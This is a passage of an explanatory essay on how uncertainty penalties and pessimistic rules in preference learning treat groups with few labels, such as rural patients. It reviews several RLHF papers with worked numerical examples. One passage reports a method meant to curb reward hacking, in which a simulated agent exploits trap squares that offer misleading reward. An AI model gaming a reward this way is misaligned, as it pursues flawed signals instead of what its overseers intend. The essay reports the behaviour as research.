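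In the earlier choice between options A and B, rural residents had judged B only nine times. The average of the two groups' standard errors is 0.035 for A and 0.085 for B. At k = 2, choosing by lower bounds loses at most 0.14 if A is the better option, but up to 0.34 if B is better. The larger figure exceeds B's estimated lead of 0.125.

Worst-case reasoning alone does not favor pessimism over optimism. If the developers were optimistic and chose the option with the highest upper bound, û + k·s, a similar argument would limit the loss to 2k·s(â), where â is the option they chose. If any option might be the best, neither rule can guarantee a loss smaller than 2k times the largest standard error. With two options, pessimism gives the stronger guarantee when the better option has the smaller standard error, and optimism does when it has the larger one.

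Pessimism is therefore best justified where past decisions were good. This may be true of medical records, because doctors try to choose good treatments. The health service's labels are more likely to cover city residents' favorite answers than rural residents' favorites.

### Measuring value from the status quo

Because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, the labels alone don't give an option a lowest plausible value. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, solve this by measuring each policy against a reference policy. They choose the policy π with the highest value of

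min over plausible r of [ V(π; r) − V(π_ref; r) ]

where V(π; r) is the average reward of π's answers if r is the true reward. The reference can be whatever produced one of the two answers in each comparison, which in practice often means an earlier version of the assistant.

The reference policy receives no penalty because its reward difference from itself is zero under every plausible reward. A policy that changes one answer in a hundred receives a small penalty because the other 99 answers cancel in the comparison. The method therefore penalizes options close to the status quo only lightly, even if nobody knows whether the status quo is good.

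Suppose A is the health service's current assistant. Rural residents' estimated gain from switching to B is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.16 if the errors in the two estimates are independent. City residents' estimated loss is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03. Subtracting k standard errors for each group reduces B's total lead of 0.25 by 0.19k, so A ranks higher when k is above 1.3. When the developers calculated a separate bound for each option, B stayed ahead until k = 2.5.

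Equal margins cancel when the developers add up separate bounds, but not when they measure B against A, the status quo. If the rural standard error were 0.15 on both options, B would then lose at any k above 1.04. A is not penalized, even though rural residents have judged it no more often than B.

The penalty's effect on each group therefore depends on who shaped the reference policy. A policy trained on the pooled labels mostly reflects city tastes, so rural residents must provide strong evidence for any change they want, while city residents keep what they have by default.

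The developers could change the decision without changing any labels by choosing a different reference. If the reference were a policy that gives A and B equally often, A and B would be equally far from it and receive the same penalty, so B would rank above A at every k. Above k = 1.3, the developers would keep the reference policy, because it is the only policy with no penalty.

Park and colleagues also use this method to give each person a separate policy, with a separate reference if the developers want one. City residents would then keep A in any case. Rural residents would get B up to k = 1.9 and A above that, even though giving them B would no longer make city residents worse off. In a shared assistant, rejecting B at least gives city residents what they prefer. With personal policies, if the estimates are right, rejecting B harms rural residents without benefiting anyone.

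Sharing data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Park and colleagues use confidence sets that allow for error in the traits everyone shares, which shrinks as the total number of labels grows, and error in each person's weights on those traits, which shrinks only with that person's own labels. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid a loss of order √(K/n) for a person with K weights and n labels.

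For a single shared assistant, they first combine everyone's rewards for an answer into one number:

(1/α)·log( average of exp(α·r) )

For negative α, this is the entropic formula from Hahami and colleagues with α = −1/β, applied across people instead of plausible rewards. The method then takes the worst case relative to a single reference policy, so everyone's gains and losses are still measured against that same policy.

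Park and colleagues drop pessimism when they sort people into clusters, because a confidence set would have to allow for every possible way of sorting them. The resulting guarantee assumes that the data cover every policy, not just the best one. Their experiments also leave out the penalty, for computational reasons. The main experiment trains on the choices of the five most active annotators, with each annotator's data cut to 5,373 comparisons, so it has no group with few labels.

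### A confidence set for each party

Zhong and colleagues estimate each party's reward from shared traits, as SharedRep-RLHF does, and build a confidence set around the estimate. They then apply a utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian rule to each policy's lowest plausible values and pick the policy with the highest result.

Up to a constant, all three rules have the same limit on the loss compared with the best policy:

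C*·√( (r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n )

Here d is the number of features that describe an answer, r is the number of shared traits, M is the number of parties, n is the number of labels per party, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. C* measures how poorly the data cover the best policy, using the value for the worst-covered party.

A limit based on the worst party's error suits the egalitarian rule, but it can greatly overstate the loss under the utilitarian one. Suppose 23 parties each have an error of 0.05 and one has an error of 0.60. The utilitarian loss depends on the average error, which is about 0.07, but the limit uses 0.60.

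When parties supply different numbers of labels, Zhong and colleagues replace n with the smallest of those numbers. In their simulation, this number also sets the size of every party's confidence set. If the health service did the same, it would treat the city estimates as if they came from only 25 labels. The rural group's value would then fall no further than the city group's, as long as both groups divide their labels among the options in the same way.

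This removes the protection that the egalitarian rule gave rural residents in the choice between C and D. The rule selected C because the standard error was 0.10 for rural values and only 0.02 for city values. If the standard error is 0.10 for both groups, D's lowest value is 0.02 above C's at every k. Developers who want pessimism to give a sparse group priority therefore need to base the size of each group's confidence set on that group's own labels.

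The method also has no reference policy, and its penalty grows with the size of the features that describe a policy's answers. Suppose the only feature is length in hundreds of words, and the reward per hundred words is uncertain by 0.2 in either direction. A 100-word answer then has a penalty of 0.2 and a 300-word answer has one of 0.6. If the developers instead record length as the difference from 300 words, the penalties become 0.4 and 0. The probability of every label is the same in both cases, but the penalty now favours the long answer because its baseline is an arbitrary zero point rather than the status quo.

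The researchers tested this method in the simulation with 24 parties, using three requests and nine possible answers. Each of the three clusters has its own favourite answers, and another answer suits all three moderately well. The researchers varied the minimum number of labels per party from 150 to 3,000 and repeated each setting 100 times. At every minimum, their method came closer to the best Nash welfare than separate rewards or either version of the pooled reward.

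This does not show that pessimism helped, because all three alternatives use plain estimates and neither the main text nor the appendix reports a run that combines the shared traits with plain estimates. More accurate estimates from the shared traits may explain the whole gain over separate rewards. With 150 labels, the typical error in the estimated rewards was 0.40 with shared traits and 0.62 without them. With 3,000 labels, the errors were 0.12 and 0.23. The gain over pooling could come from keeping the parties' preferences apart.

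The simulation also leaves out the situation that worries critics. Every party with few labels shares its tastes with parties in its cluster that have twice as many, so no group has a preference that could be learned only from its own few labels. Each party also spreads its comparisons evenly over the answers, so no answer has much less evidence than the rest.

### When caution becomes a coin toss

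Some preferences can't be represented by any reward, such as when a group prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues work directly with margins. If 65% of a group prefers one answer to another, the margin is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. They average the groups' margins with equal weight and look for a von Neumann winner, which is a lottery over answers that no rival answer beats on average.

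To be cautious, they subtract a penalty from the margin in both directions:

B = √( 2·log(4·M·S·A²/δ) / n_min )

S is the number of requests and A is the number of answers. The penalty on a comparison between two answers depends on n_min, the number of times the least-sampled party has compared them, so one party's shortage of labels sets the penalty for everyone.

With two answers, let x be the average margin in favour of the better one, and p the probability that the lottery picks it. The lottery's penalised margin is p(x − B) against a rival that always gives the worse answer, and −(1 − p)(x + B) against one that always gives the better answer. The method picks the p that maximises the lower of these two margins.

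If B is no larger than x, the method always gives the better answer. If B is larger, both numbers are negative and the best p makes them equal:

p(B − x) = (1 − p)(B + x), so p = (B + x) / (2B)

For a margin of 0.3, the probability of choosing the better answer falls from 1 to 0.8 at B = 0.5 and to 0.575 at B = 2. As the penalty grows, this probability approaches 0.5, whichever answer the assistant gives now.

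Suppose again that 60% of each group prefers a new answer, so that x = 0.2. With 900 labels from each group and δ = 0.05, B is 0.12 and the assistant always gives the new answer. With 900 city labels but only 25 rural ones, B is 0.72 and the assistant gives the new answer only 64% of the time. If the developers had used only the city labels, the assistant would have given the new answer every time. Adding the 25 rural labels therefore makes the result worse for both groups, even though most of those labels favor the new answer.

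A coin toss can still be better for rural residents than a return to the status quo. If they strongly prefer a new answer and the average margin is in its favour, this method gives that answer more than half the time. A large enough penalty measured against the current assistant would rule it out.

With three answers, the penalty can favour the one with the least evidence. Suppose the three are tied, and the least-sampled group has compared the first two about 1,450 times but each of them with the third only about 15 times. The penalty is 0.1 for comparing the first two answers and 1 for each pair that includes the third. The method gives the third answer 49% of the time and each of the others 26%. This is because it guards against a rival that gives the third answer, and the only way to avoid losing to that answer is to give it too. A lower confidence bound would penalise the third answer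 most, so it would have the opposite effect.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method with two parties and three answers, repeating each setting 500 times. The smaller party made between 400 and 4,000 comparisons and the larger party twice as many. The best answer led the second by an average margin of only 0.021. By their formula, the penalty on that comparison fell from 0.33 to 0.10 as the data grew, so the lottery between the top two answers shifted from about 53:47 to about 60:40.

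Pooling all the labels, the method used for comparison, picks the second-best answer because the larger party counts double, and this falls 0.021 short of the best answer. The lotteries fall short by about 0.010 with the least data and 0.008 with the most. But a fair coin flip between the top two answers would also fall short by only about 0.010, so most of the lotteries' advantage over pooling comes from choosing at random.

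This test again lacks a comparison without the penalty. If errors are normally distributed, averaging the two parties' margins with equal weight and choosing the apparent winner would lose about 0.007 with the least data and 0.002 with the most. Equal weighting helped in this test, and the penalty probably made the result worse. The penalty is also larger than necessary. Zhong and colleagues report that a penalty half the size would still have covered the true margins in at least 99.4% of runs. With the full penalty, the smaller party would need about 99,000 comparisons before the method reliably stopped mixing the top two answers.

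### A median that limits what one person can do

People who know how developers combine preferences may exaggerate their own. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen under Zhong and colleagues' pessimistic method. In its example, one rater cares only about a first trait and another only about a second. Answer a scores 0.5 on both traits, and answer b scores 0.75 on the first and zero on the second. If both raters are honest, a wins with an average value of 0.5, against 0.375 for b. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second trait, the average for a falls to 0.25 and b wins with 0.375. The winning answer's true value to the first rater rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and its true value to the second falls from 0.5 to zero.

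Their remedy, called a pessimistic median, starts by estimating each rater's weight on every trait, along with a confidence set. It then takes the median weight across raters for each trait and scores a policy by the worst medians that the confidence sets allow.

Suppose three city raters have estimated weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on a trait, each with a margin of 0.05. Two rural raters have estimated weights of 0.6 and 0.7, with much larger margins. The table shows the lowest plausible median and average.

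| | Plain estimates | Rural margin 0.5 | Rural margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.23 | −1.57 |

Once a rater's lower bound falls below the median, lowering it further doesn't change the median. A rater with very few labels then counts as one person who doesn't value the trait. If the bounds were averaged instead, that rater's bound could outweigh everyone else's.

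The median also has a drawback for minorities. If 40% of people give a trait a weight of 1 and the rest give it zero, the average weight is 0.4 but the median is zero, no matter how many labels the 40% supply. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population and that each provides the same number of labels. The health service meets neither condition. If every label came from a different person, rural residents would be 25 of 925 raters, and the median would reflect city residents' preferences.

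Their guarantee on average welfare needs good data only on the best policy, but it depends on the rater whose labels cover that policy worst. It also multiplies that rater's error by the number of raters. To keep this part of the limit constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater must supply four times as many labels. (The limit may be far above the real loss.)

Their limit on what a rater can gain by lying requires much broader label coverage. It depends on how well that rater's labels cover every policy, because a lie could push the system towards any of them. The guarantee against manipulation is therefore weakest for raters who have judged only a narrow range of answers. They also prove that with M raters, a method under which nobody ever gains by lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/M of the best possible welfare, so perfect protection is not a realistic alternative.

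### A direct test of the penalty

*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that pessimism helps in offline preference learning. Its method predicts a reward from the features of both the person and the answer. One example is an assistant trained on the choices of college students and then used by preschool children. The penalty applies to combinations of person and answer unlike those in the data, so it could fall on answers like B for rural patients even if the service had plenty of data on B from the city.

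Like Zhong and colleagues, they assume that a few underlying factors explain most of the variation. Their main method calculates the penalty only for those factors, so it doesn't penalise an answer for uncertainty about details that hardly affect anyone's preferences.

The researchers simulated ten options with between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons and ran each setting 20 times. Most comparisons involved the same two options, and the researchers varied the size of this imbalance. Two methods used the same estimates, but only one subtracted a penalty. The method without a penalty did worst at every level of imbalance, and the differences between the methods grew as the imbalance increased. The version with a few underlying factors did best, although it changes the estimates as well as the penalty.

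This supports the defenders of pessimism, but the simulation favoured pessimism. The people came from a single random distribution, so some options were short of data but no group was. The rarely tested options were also close substitutes for a well-tested one. In the imbalance test, the weights that determine who likes each rarely tested option had a similarity of at least 0.94 to those for the well-tested option, on a correlation-like scale where 1 means identical. In another test, with a single underlying factor, the nine options other than the baseline were equally good for every person.

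Falling back on the well-tested option does little harm under those conditions. For the health service, this would be like B being almost a copy of A. Lee and colleagues did not test a group whose best option is both rarely tested and unlike anything other people have judged. That is the case in which a penalty could hurt rural residents most.

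## Whether spread in ratings is error or disagreement

Suppose nine rural residents rate the same answer and their scores range from 2 to 10. The spread could mean that the health service has measured the group's opinion badly, or that rural residents want different things. More labels would make the average more precise, but they wouldn't reduce real disagreement. A penalty on the spread itself doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, unlike a margin for estimation error, so it can keep lowering an answer's score long after the developers know how good the answer is.

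### A penalty that never shrinks

In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose among several candidate answers to a request without retraining the model. Each candidate has n ratings, with an average of μ̂ and a standard deviation of σ̂, which is the typical distance between one rating and the average. With probability 1 − δ, every candidate's true average is at least

μ̂ − c·σ̂·√( log(K/δ) / n ) − (a term that is the same for every candidate)

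where K is the number of candidates and c is a constant. Since σ̂/√n is the standard error, this is a lower confidence bound whose multiple k grows slowly with the number of candidates.

The last term doesn't affect the ranking, so Zou and colleagues derive a simpler rule, which picks the answer with the highest μ̂ − λσ̂. In the derivation, λ equals c·√(log(K/δ)/n), so raising the number of raters from 5 to 500 should cut it to a tenth. In practice, they treat λ as a setting to tune on held-out data. If developers then leave it fixed, the penalty no longer depends on how many people gave ratings. Zou and colleagues recognise that the bound deals with estimation error and that a large spread often reflects real disagreement. They see it as an advantage that one formula can both guard against error and mark down controversial answers.

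Their main rule applies the entropic formula to the individual ratings instead. A variant, the ε rule, takes all answers whose entropic score is within 0.25 points of the best and picks the least disputed one, meaning the one with the smallest σ̂.

Disagreement also lowers an ordinary lower bound, because the standard error includes the spread in ratings, σ̂. An answer with twice the spread needs four times as many raters for the same margin. Pessimism therefore reduces a divided group's estimate more than a united group's when both have the same number of labels, but the service can shrink that disadvantage by collecting more labels.

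### Rejecting an improvement that harms nobody

Suppose everyone rates answer X at 8. Nine tenths of people also rate answer Y at 8, and the other tenth, who live furthest from a clinic, rate it at 10. Y has an average of 8.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so at λ = 0.5 its pessimistic score is 8.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 7.9. X still scores 8, so it is chosen even though nobody prefers it.

| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
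|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8 | 8.20 | Y |
| Average − 0.5σ | 8 | 7.90 | X |
| Entropic formula, β = 1 | 8 | 8.09 | Y |
| ε rule (smaller spread wins a near-tie) | spread 0 | spread 0.6 | X |
| Geometric mean | 8 | 8.18 | Y |
| Minimum | 8 | 8 | tie |

A rule that averages an increasing function of each rating can't make this mistake, because switching from X to Y raises a tenth of the terms in the average and lowers none. The logarithm and the entropic formula both avoid it for this reason, but approximations to them may not. Hahami and colleagues' normal approximation to the entropic formula, μ − σ²/(2β), ranks X above Y when β is below 0.9.

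Fan and colleagues call the missing property monotonicity, which means welfare must rise if somebody gains and nobody loses. They describe it as the most basic requirement of a welfare function.

How much people gain makes no difference to the mistake. If everyone starts with the same rating and a share q of them then gain d points, the average rises by q·d and the standard deviation rises from zero to d·√(q(1 − q)). The penalised score falls whenever

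λ > √( q / (1 − q) )

and d has dropped out. At λ = 0.5, the rule rejects any such improvement that reaches fewer than one person in five. Zou and colleagues also compare methods by their average rating minus about two standard deviations. On that measure, an improvement of this kind counts as a loss unless it reaches about four raters in five.

The formula depends on a group's share of the ratings, not its share of the population. If the health service pools its ratings, rural residents supply 25 of the 925. At any λ above 1/6, the rule then rejects an improvement that only rural residents notice. Rural residents make up half of the patients, and if they also supplied half of the ratings, the rule would reject that improvement only if λ exceeded 1.

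A lower confidence bound can also reject Y, but only while there are few ratings. At k = 2, Y's bound is about 7.96 with 25 raters, 8.08 with 100 and 8.16 with 900, and it overtakes X at about 36 raters. Some caution is reasonable with so few ratings, because if 25 people rate both answers and none prefers X, as much as 11% of the population could still prefer it, at 95% confidence.

A penalty on spread does protect people in other cases. Suppose nine tenths of people rate one answer at 8 and the rest rate it at 2, while everyone rates another at 7. The divisive answer wins on the plain average, by 7.4 to 7, but loses when 0.5σ is subtracted, which lowers its score to 6.5. It also loses on the geometric mean, at 6.96, so developers can have this protection without turning down Y. The standard deviation is the same whether a tenth of people are two points better off than everyone else or two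 points worse off, so the penalty is the same in both cases.

### What the human ratings measured

Zou and colleagues had five people rate each chosen answer from 0 to 10. The baseline picks the candidate with the highest average score.

| | Average rating | Spread between raters | Average on the worst tenth of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, baseline | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All requests, ε rule | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
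| Most disputed fifth, baseline | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Most disputed fifth, ε rule | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

No method can get a higher average rating than one that always picks the response with the highest true average. Unless the rise in the average rating is due to chance, the baseline's scores must therefore have contained errors, and avoiding spread must have avoided some of them. The experiment supports the penalty as a guard against error, but it doesn't show whether the penalty treats real disagreement well.

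A competing method by Zou and colleagues got a similar result without penalising spread. It trains a model to allow for mislabelled comparisons and then selects answers by plain average. Its answers averaged 8.17 over all requests, slightly above the ε rule, although raters disagreed about them more. Adding the ε rule left the overall average almost unchanged, at 8.15, but raised the average on disputed requests from 8.25 to 8.72.

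None of these results is broken down by rater group, so a group's average could have fallen while the overall average rose. One of their examples shows this happening to an individual rater. A user asks whether the ATF, the American agency that regulates firearms, is a violation against the American people. Five raters gave a one-sided answer 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4, and gave a more measured one 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The average rose from 5.0 to 7.2, but the rating from the person who most liked the one-sided answer fell from 9 to 7. That may be a fair trade, and every rule in the X and Y table would rank the measured answer higher on these ratings, with or without a penalty.

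Five raters are also too few to represent small groups reliably. A random panel of five has a 59% chance of including no one from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The quality checks may have narrowed the range of opinion further. The researchers scored some test items themselves and excluded raters who differed from them by more than a point on over a fifth of those items. This removes careless raters but can also remove careful ones whose tastes differ from the researchers'.

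When several human ratings aren't available, Zou and colleagues have a model reword each answer several times and measure how much a reward model's score changes. Across requests, this substitute had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the spread in human ratings, or 0.41 after allowing for answer length and average score. It can be badly wrong in individual cases. All the raters gave the same score to an answer to a simple riddle about a race, but the reward model's score varied widely with the wording. For a probability calculation that broke off before the end, the reward model's score didn't change at all, but the human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.6. A penalty based on this substitute partly reflects the reward model's sensitivity to wording, which is neither a shortage of labels nor a difference in taste.

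### How much of the spread is preference

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two public datasets in which several people compared each pair of answers. Leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes. More than 75% of the disagreements involved individual taste or different readings of an unclear request. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or taken less seriously, played a part in 14% and 24%. (One disagreement can have several causes.)

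Those figures rest on the researchers' judgement of why people disagreed, and when three of them sorted the same examples separately, they agreed only moderately. The researchers also tested whether reward models' predictions are less confident when raters disagree. On one dataset, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority verdicts gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed and 80% when they were divided. Training on every individual label lowered both figures to about 66%, but still didn't distinguish agreement from disagreement.

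Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't record a preference. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the same dataset, one person's scores for two near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. The researchers examined 44 large differences on exactly identical exchanges and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real opinion. Because all 44 cases were already contradictory, they don't show how common ratings without a real opinion are among labels in general.

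Inconsistency doesn't simply average out. On a second dataset, about harmful requests, the more consistent half of raters scored requests 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But that filter may be biased, because someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful will always look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. If that holds more widely, developers have no reason to assume that a group's labels are careless just because the group often disagrees with the majority.

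Asking the same people to rate again is the direct way to separate error from disagreement. If their mistakes on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is 0.6, the lasting differences have a standard deviation of 0.77. Both error and disagreement still contribute to the standard error when the sample is small, because another 25 residents would have had different tastes and made different mistakes.

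Small retests suggest that both error and disagreement are substantial. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it "much better" and in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". The scale had a middle option, so a change wasn't always a reversal. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two answers were. Individuals gave stable judgements when they saw the same pair again, but agreement between people on overall similarity was only 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Judging similarity isn't the same as stating a preference, but the result shows that people can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another.

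Retests can miss disagreement caused by an ambiguous question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give the same answers again on a retest, so their disagreement would look like a difference in taste, even though a clearer question might remove it.

Making people choose a single answer can make them look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked each of three answers to a request as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 requests. On 79% of the requests, at least two answers had majority support. For example, when asked when Malaysia became independent, people can defend both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The 79% is weaker evidence than it appears,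 because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of requests. Still, if these people had been made to pick one answer, many would have seemed to disagree about answers they all found acceptable.

### Methods that merge the two

Some methods are designed to treat disagreement as error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the greater disagreement on complex or ambiguous requests as noise that depends on the request. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses disagreement to infer a correct label for each comparison and a reliability score for each rater. It tests this on the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement to taste. When 97% of the labels come from the city, such a method could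 easily give rural raters low reliability scores because their preferences consistently differ from the majority's.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines the two sources of spread on purpose. With the weights simplified, an action's score is

μ / (1 + a·σ_m + b·σ_h)

Here μ is the action's estimated value, σ_m is the disagreement among the system's estimates of that value, and σ_h is the spread in human annotators' rewards. The weights a and b set the size of the discount. The argument for combining σ_m and σ_h is that a reward is less trustworthy when either the models or the people disagree, so a system that optimizes strongly for it is more likely to exploit a mistake.

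That argument assumes that the error in the reward grows with both kinds of spread. This is reasonable when there is one correct reward, as in Singha's tests. In one test, a simulated agent crosses a grid containing trap squares that offer a misleading reward. The discount cut visits to the traps from about 4,290 to 274. But the three annotators were simulated too, and nobody in the grid could benefit from a trap, so the test includes no group whose minority preference deserves to count.

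In the X and Y example, this formula has the same problem as the average minus 0.5σ. Even if σ_m is zero, it ranks X above Y once b exceeds 0.042. The formula also depends on where zero falls on the scale. Dividing a negative value by a number above 1 brings it closer to zero, so if the discount halved the value of an action worth −2, disagreement would raise its score to −1. Singha's guarantees cover values of zero or more, but Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero.

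Developers can keep the disagreement instead. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends recording each person's label separately, though it concedes that real variation is still hard to tell from error in practice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains several reward functions so that the share that scores an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. This method needs no information about who the raters are, but its reward functions reflect the raters, not the population. If 3% of the raters were rural, only about 3% of the reward functions would need to reflect a distinctly rural preference.

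### What the curve stands for

Applying a concave function φ to people's values avoids the mistake with X and Y, but developers still have to decide whether to average over their own uncertainty before or after applying φ. The order can change which option wins, as in Fan and colleagues' coin-toss example.

Consider four options for the city and the countryside, with the two groups counting equally:

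- **Known gap:** the value is 0.8 for city residents and 0.2 for rural residents.
- **Shared doubt:** the value is 0.8 for both groups or 0.2 for both, with equal probability.
- **Opposite doubt:** the value is 0.8 for one group and 0.2 for the other, and either group is equally likely to be the one that does badly.
- **Even:** the value is 0.5 for both groups.

The table uses the logarithm for φ and converts the results back into the original units.

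| Rule | Known gap | Shared doubt | Opposite doubt | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ of each group's expected value | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected φ of each group's value | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Expected geometric mean | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average of the groups' LCBs, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Lowest possible geometric mean | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Applying φ to expected values lowers the score only when one group's expected value is lower than the other's. This suits a developer who thinks an option is fair if the evidence gives both groups the same expected value. That developer would accept such an option even when one group is certain to do badly and it is uncertain which.

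Taking the expected φ gives 0.40 in the first three columns because the rule treats a gap between two groups the same way as doubt about one group. This makes sense if φ measures how much a person benefits, so that going from 0.2 to 0.5 matters more to that person than going from 0.5 to 0.8. φ then requires no separate concern for equality.

The expected geometric mean, which Fan and colleagues maximise, comes closest to a pure concern for whoever ends up worse off. It lowers the score for opposite doubt, where one group is certain to fall behind, but not for shared doubt, where the groups end up equal. A developer who sees divided ratings but doesn't know which raters live in the countryside may face opposite doubt, because they know that one group will lose but not which one.

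The average of the lower bounds does the reverse. It falls with doubt but not with a known gap of 0.6, so on its own it gives no extra weight to people who are badly off. It also gives opposite doubt a score of 0.20, as if both groups could do badly together, although the developers know they can't. Zhong and colleagues' pessimistic version of the Nash rule would do the same if each group had its own range from 0.2 to 0.8.

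For the health service, the source of the variation also matters. If the quality of the assistant's answers varies from one request to the next, a patient who asks fifty questions gets roughly the average, so there is a good case for averaging before applying the welfare function. A mistaken estimate of what rural residents want doesn't average out, because it affects every answer they get until somebody corrects it. That is a reason to apply the welfare function to each set of values that might be true, then average the results, although this is harder to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that, when decisions follow one another, it is computationally hard to find, or even closely approximate, the policy with the highest expected Nash welfare, whereas earlier work showed how to maximise the Nash welfare of expected rewards efficiently.

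All of these rules except the bounds and the lowest possible geometric mean also need probabilities. With only nine labels on an option, developers may have no good basis for calling two possibilities equally likely. They could then rank options by the lowest geometric mean that the data allow. This rule accounts for both inequality and a lack of evidence, and it still gives opposite doubt a score of 0.40 instead of 0.20. But its score of 0.20 for shared doubt comes entirely from aversion to uncertainty, since the two groups would be equally well off either way. A developer who defends that score as protection for rural residents needs another reason to think that a mistake would harm them and not city residents.

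## How unequal preference datasets are and whether measured uncertainty shows it

So far the health service has had separate estimates and standard errors for rural residents. It can't calculate these if nobody recorded who supplied each label, and it won't have them if the developers pool the labels before measuring uncertainty.

### Who supplied the labels

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare three public datasets in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. HH is an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records its participants' backgrounds. Community Alignment is Zhang and colleagues' own dataset.

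| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | none | 473 (US, UK) | 2,215 (US, France, Brazil, India, Italy) |
| Labels separated by annotator | no | yes | yes |

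HH's annotators supplied about 1,470 comparisons each on average. If only one annotator belonged to some group, that group could have well over a thousand labels that all reflect one person's taste. The dataset doesn't show who gave which label, so nobody could check whether this happened.

A group's share of the population is a poor predictor of how many labels it has. If the balanced samples within each dataset are the same size for every country, a group that makes up a tenth of one country's people would have about 24 members and 450 comparisons in PRISM, but about 44 members and 3,000 comparisons in Community Alignment.

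### Few people, few labels each, or noisy labels

More labels from the same people add less than the count suggests, because a person's labels resemble one another. If each person supplies m labels and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n labels are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose 25 rural residents each give 19 labels on a style of answer, as the median PRISM participant might, and ρ is 0.1. Their 475 labels are worth about 170. At 67 labels each, they would supply 1,675, worth about 220. However many labels these 25 people give, the total can never be worth more than 250.

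For an approval rate near one half, treating all 1,675 labels as independent would give a standard error of about 0.012, when the correct figure is about 0.034. The margin would then be roughly a third of the size it should be, and the group would look well measured when it isn't.

The standard error may not show that labels are careless. Suppose 60% of rural residents prefer an answer, but a fifth of their labels are coin flips, so the observed share falls to 58% on average. The standard error hardly changes, because yes-or-no labels near an even split already vary about as much as they can. The service would need about 1.6 times as many labels to detect the preference equally reliably, but its margin would stay about the same.

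### Answers that nobody offered

A group can also supply plenty of labels without ever seeing the kind of answer it wants. Zhang and colleagues surveyed national samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries. For each of 20 everyday requests, people chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. These three contrasted traditional with secular values, and security with self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned so consistently towards secular and self-expressive values that they matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

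The researchers sampled four answers at a time from one such model, which is the usual way to produce answers for raters. On average, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a security-minded one. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers that represent diverse values, those figures rose to 60% and 53%.

To test whether this limits learning, the researchers had an AI judge relabel PRISM's answers as if it always held one of these values, then trained models on those labels. The trained models expressed the value only slightly more often than the original models did. Models trained on the more varied sets of answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the originals. A shortage of labels can't explain the weak result on PRISM, because the judge labeled every answer consistently. The experiment included no penalty for uncertainty, so it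 doesn't show whether one would have discouraged the models from giving the missing answers.

### Why a pooled model can be confidently wrong

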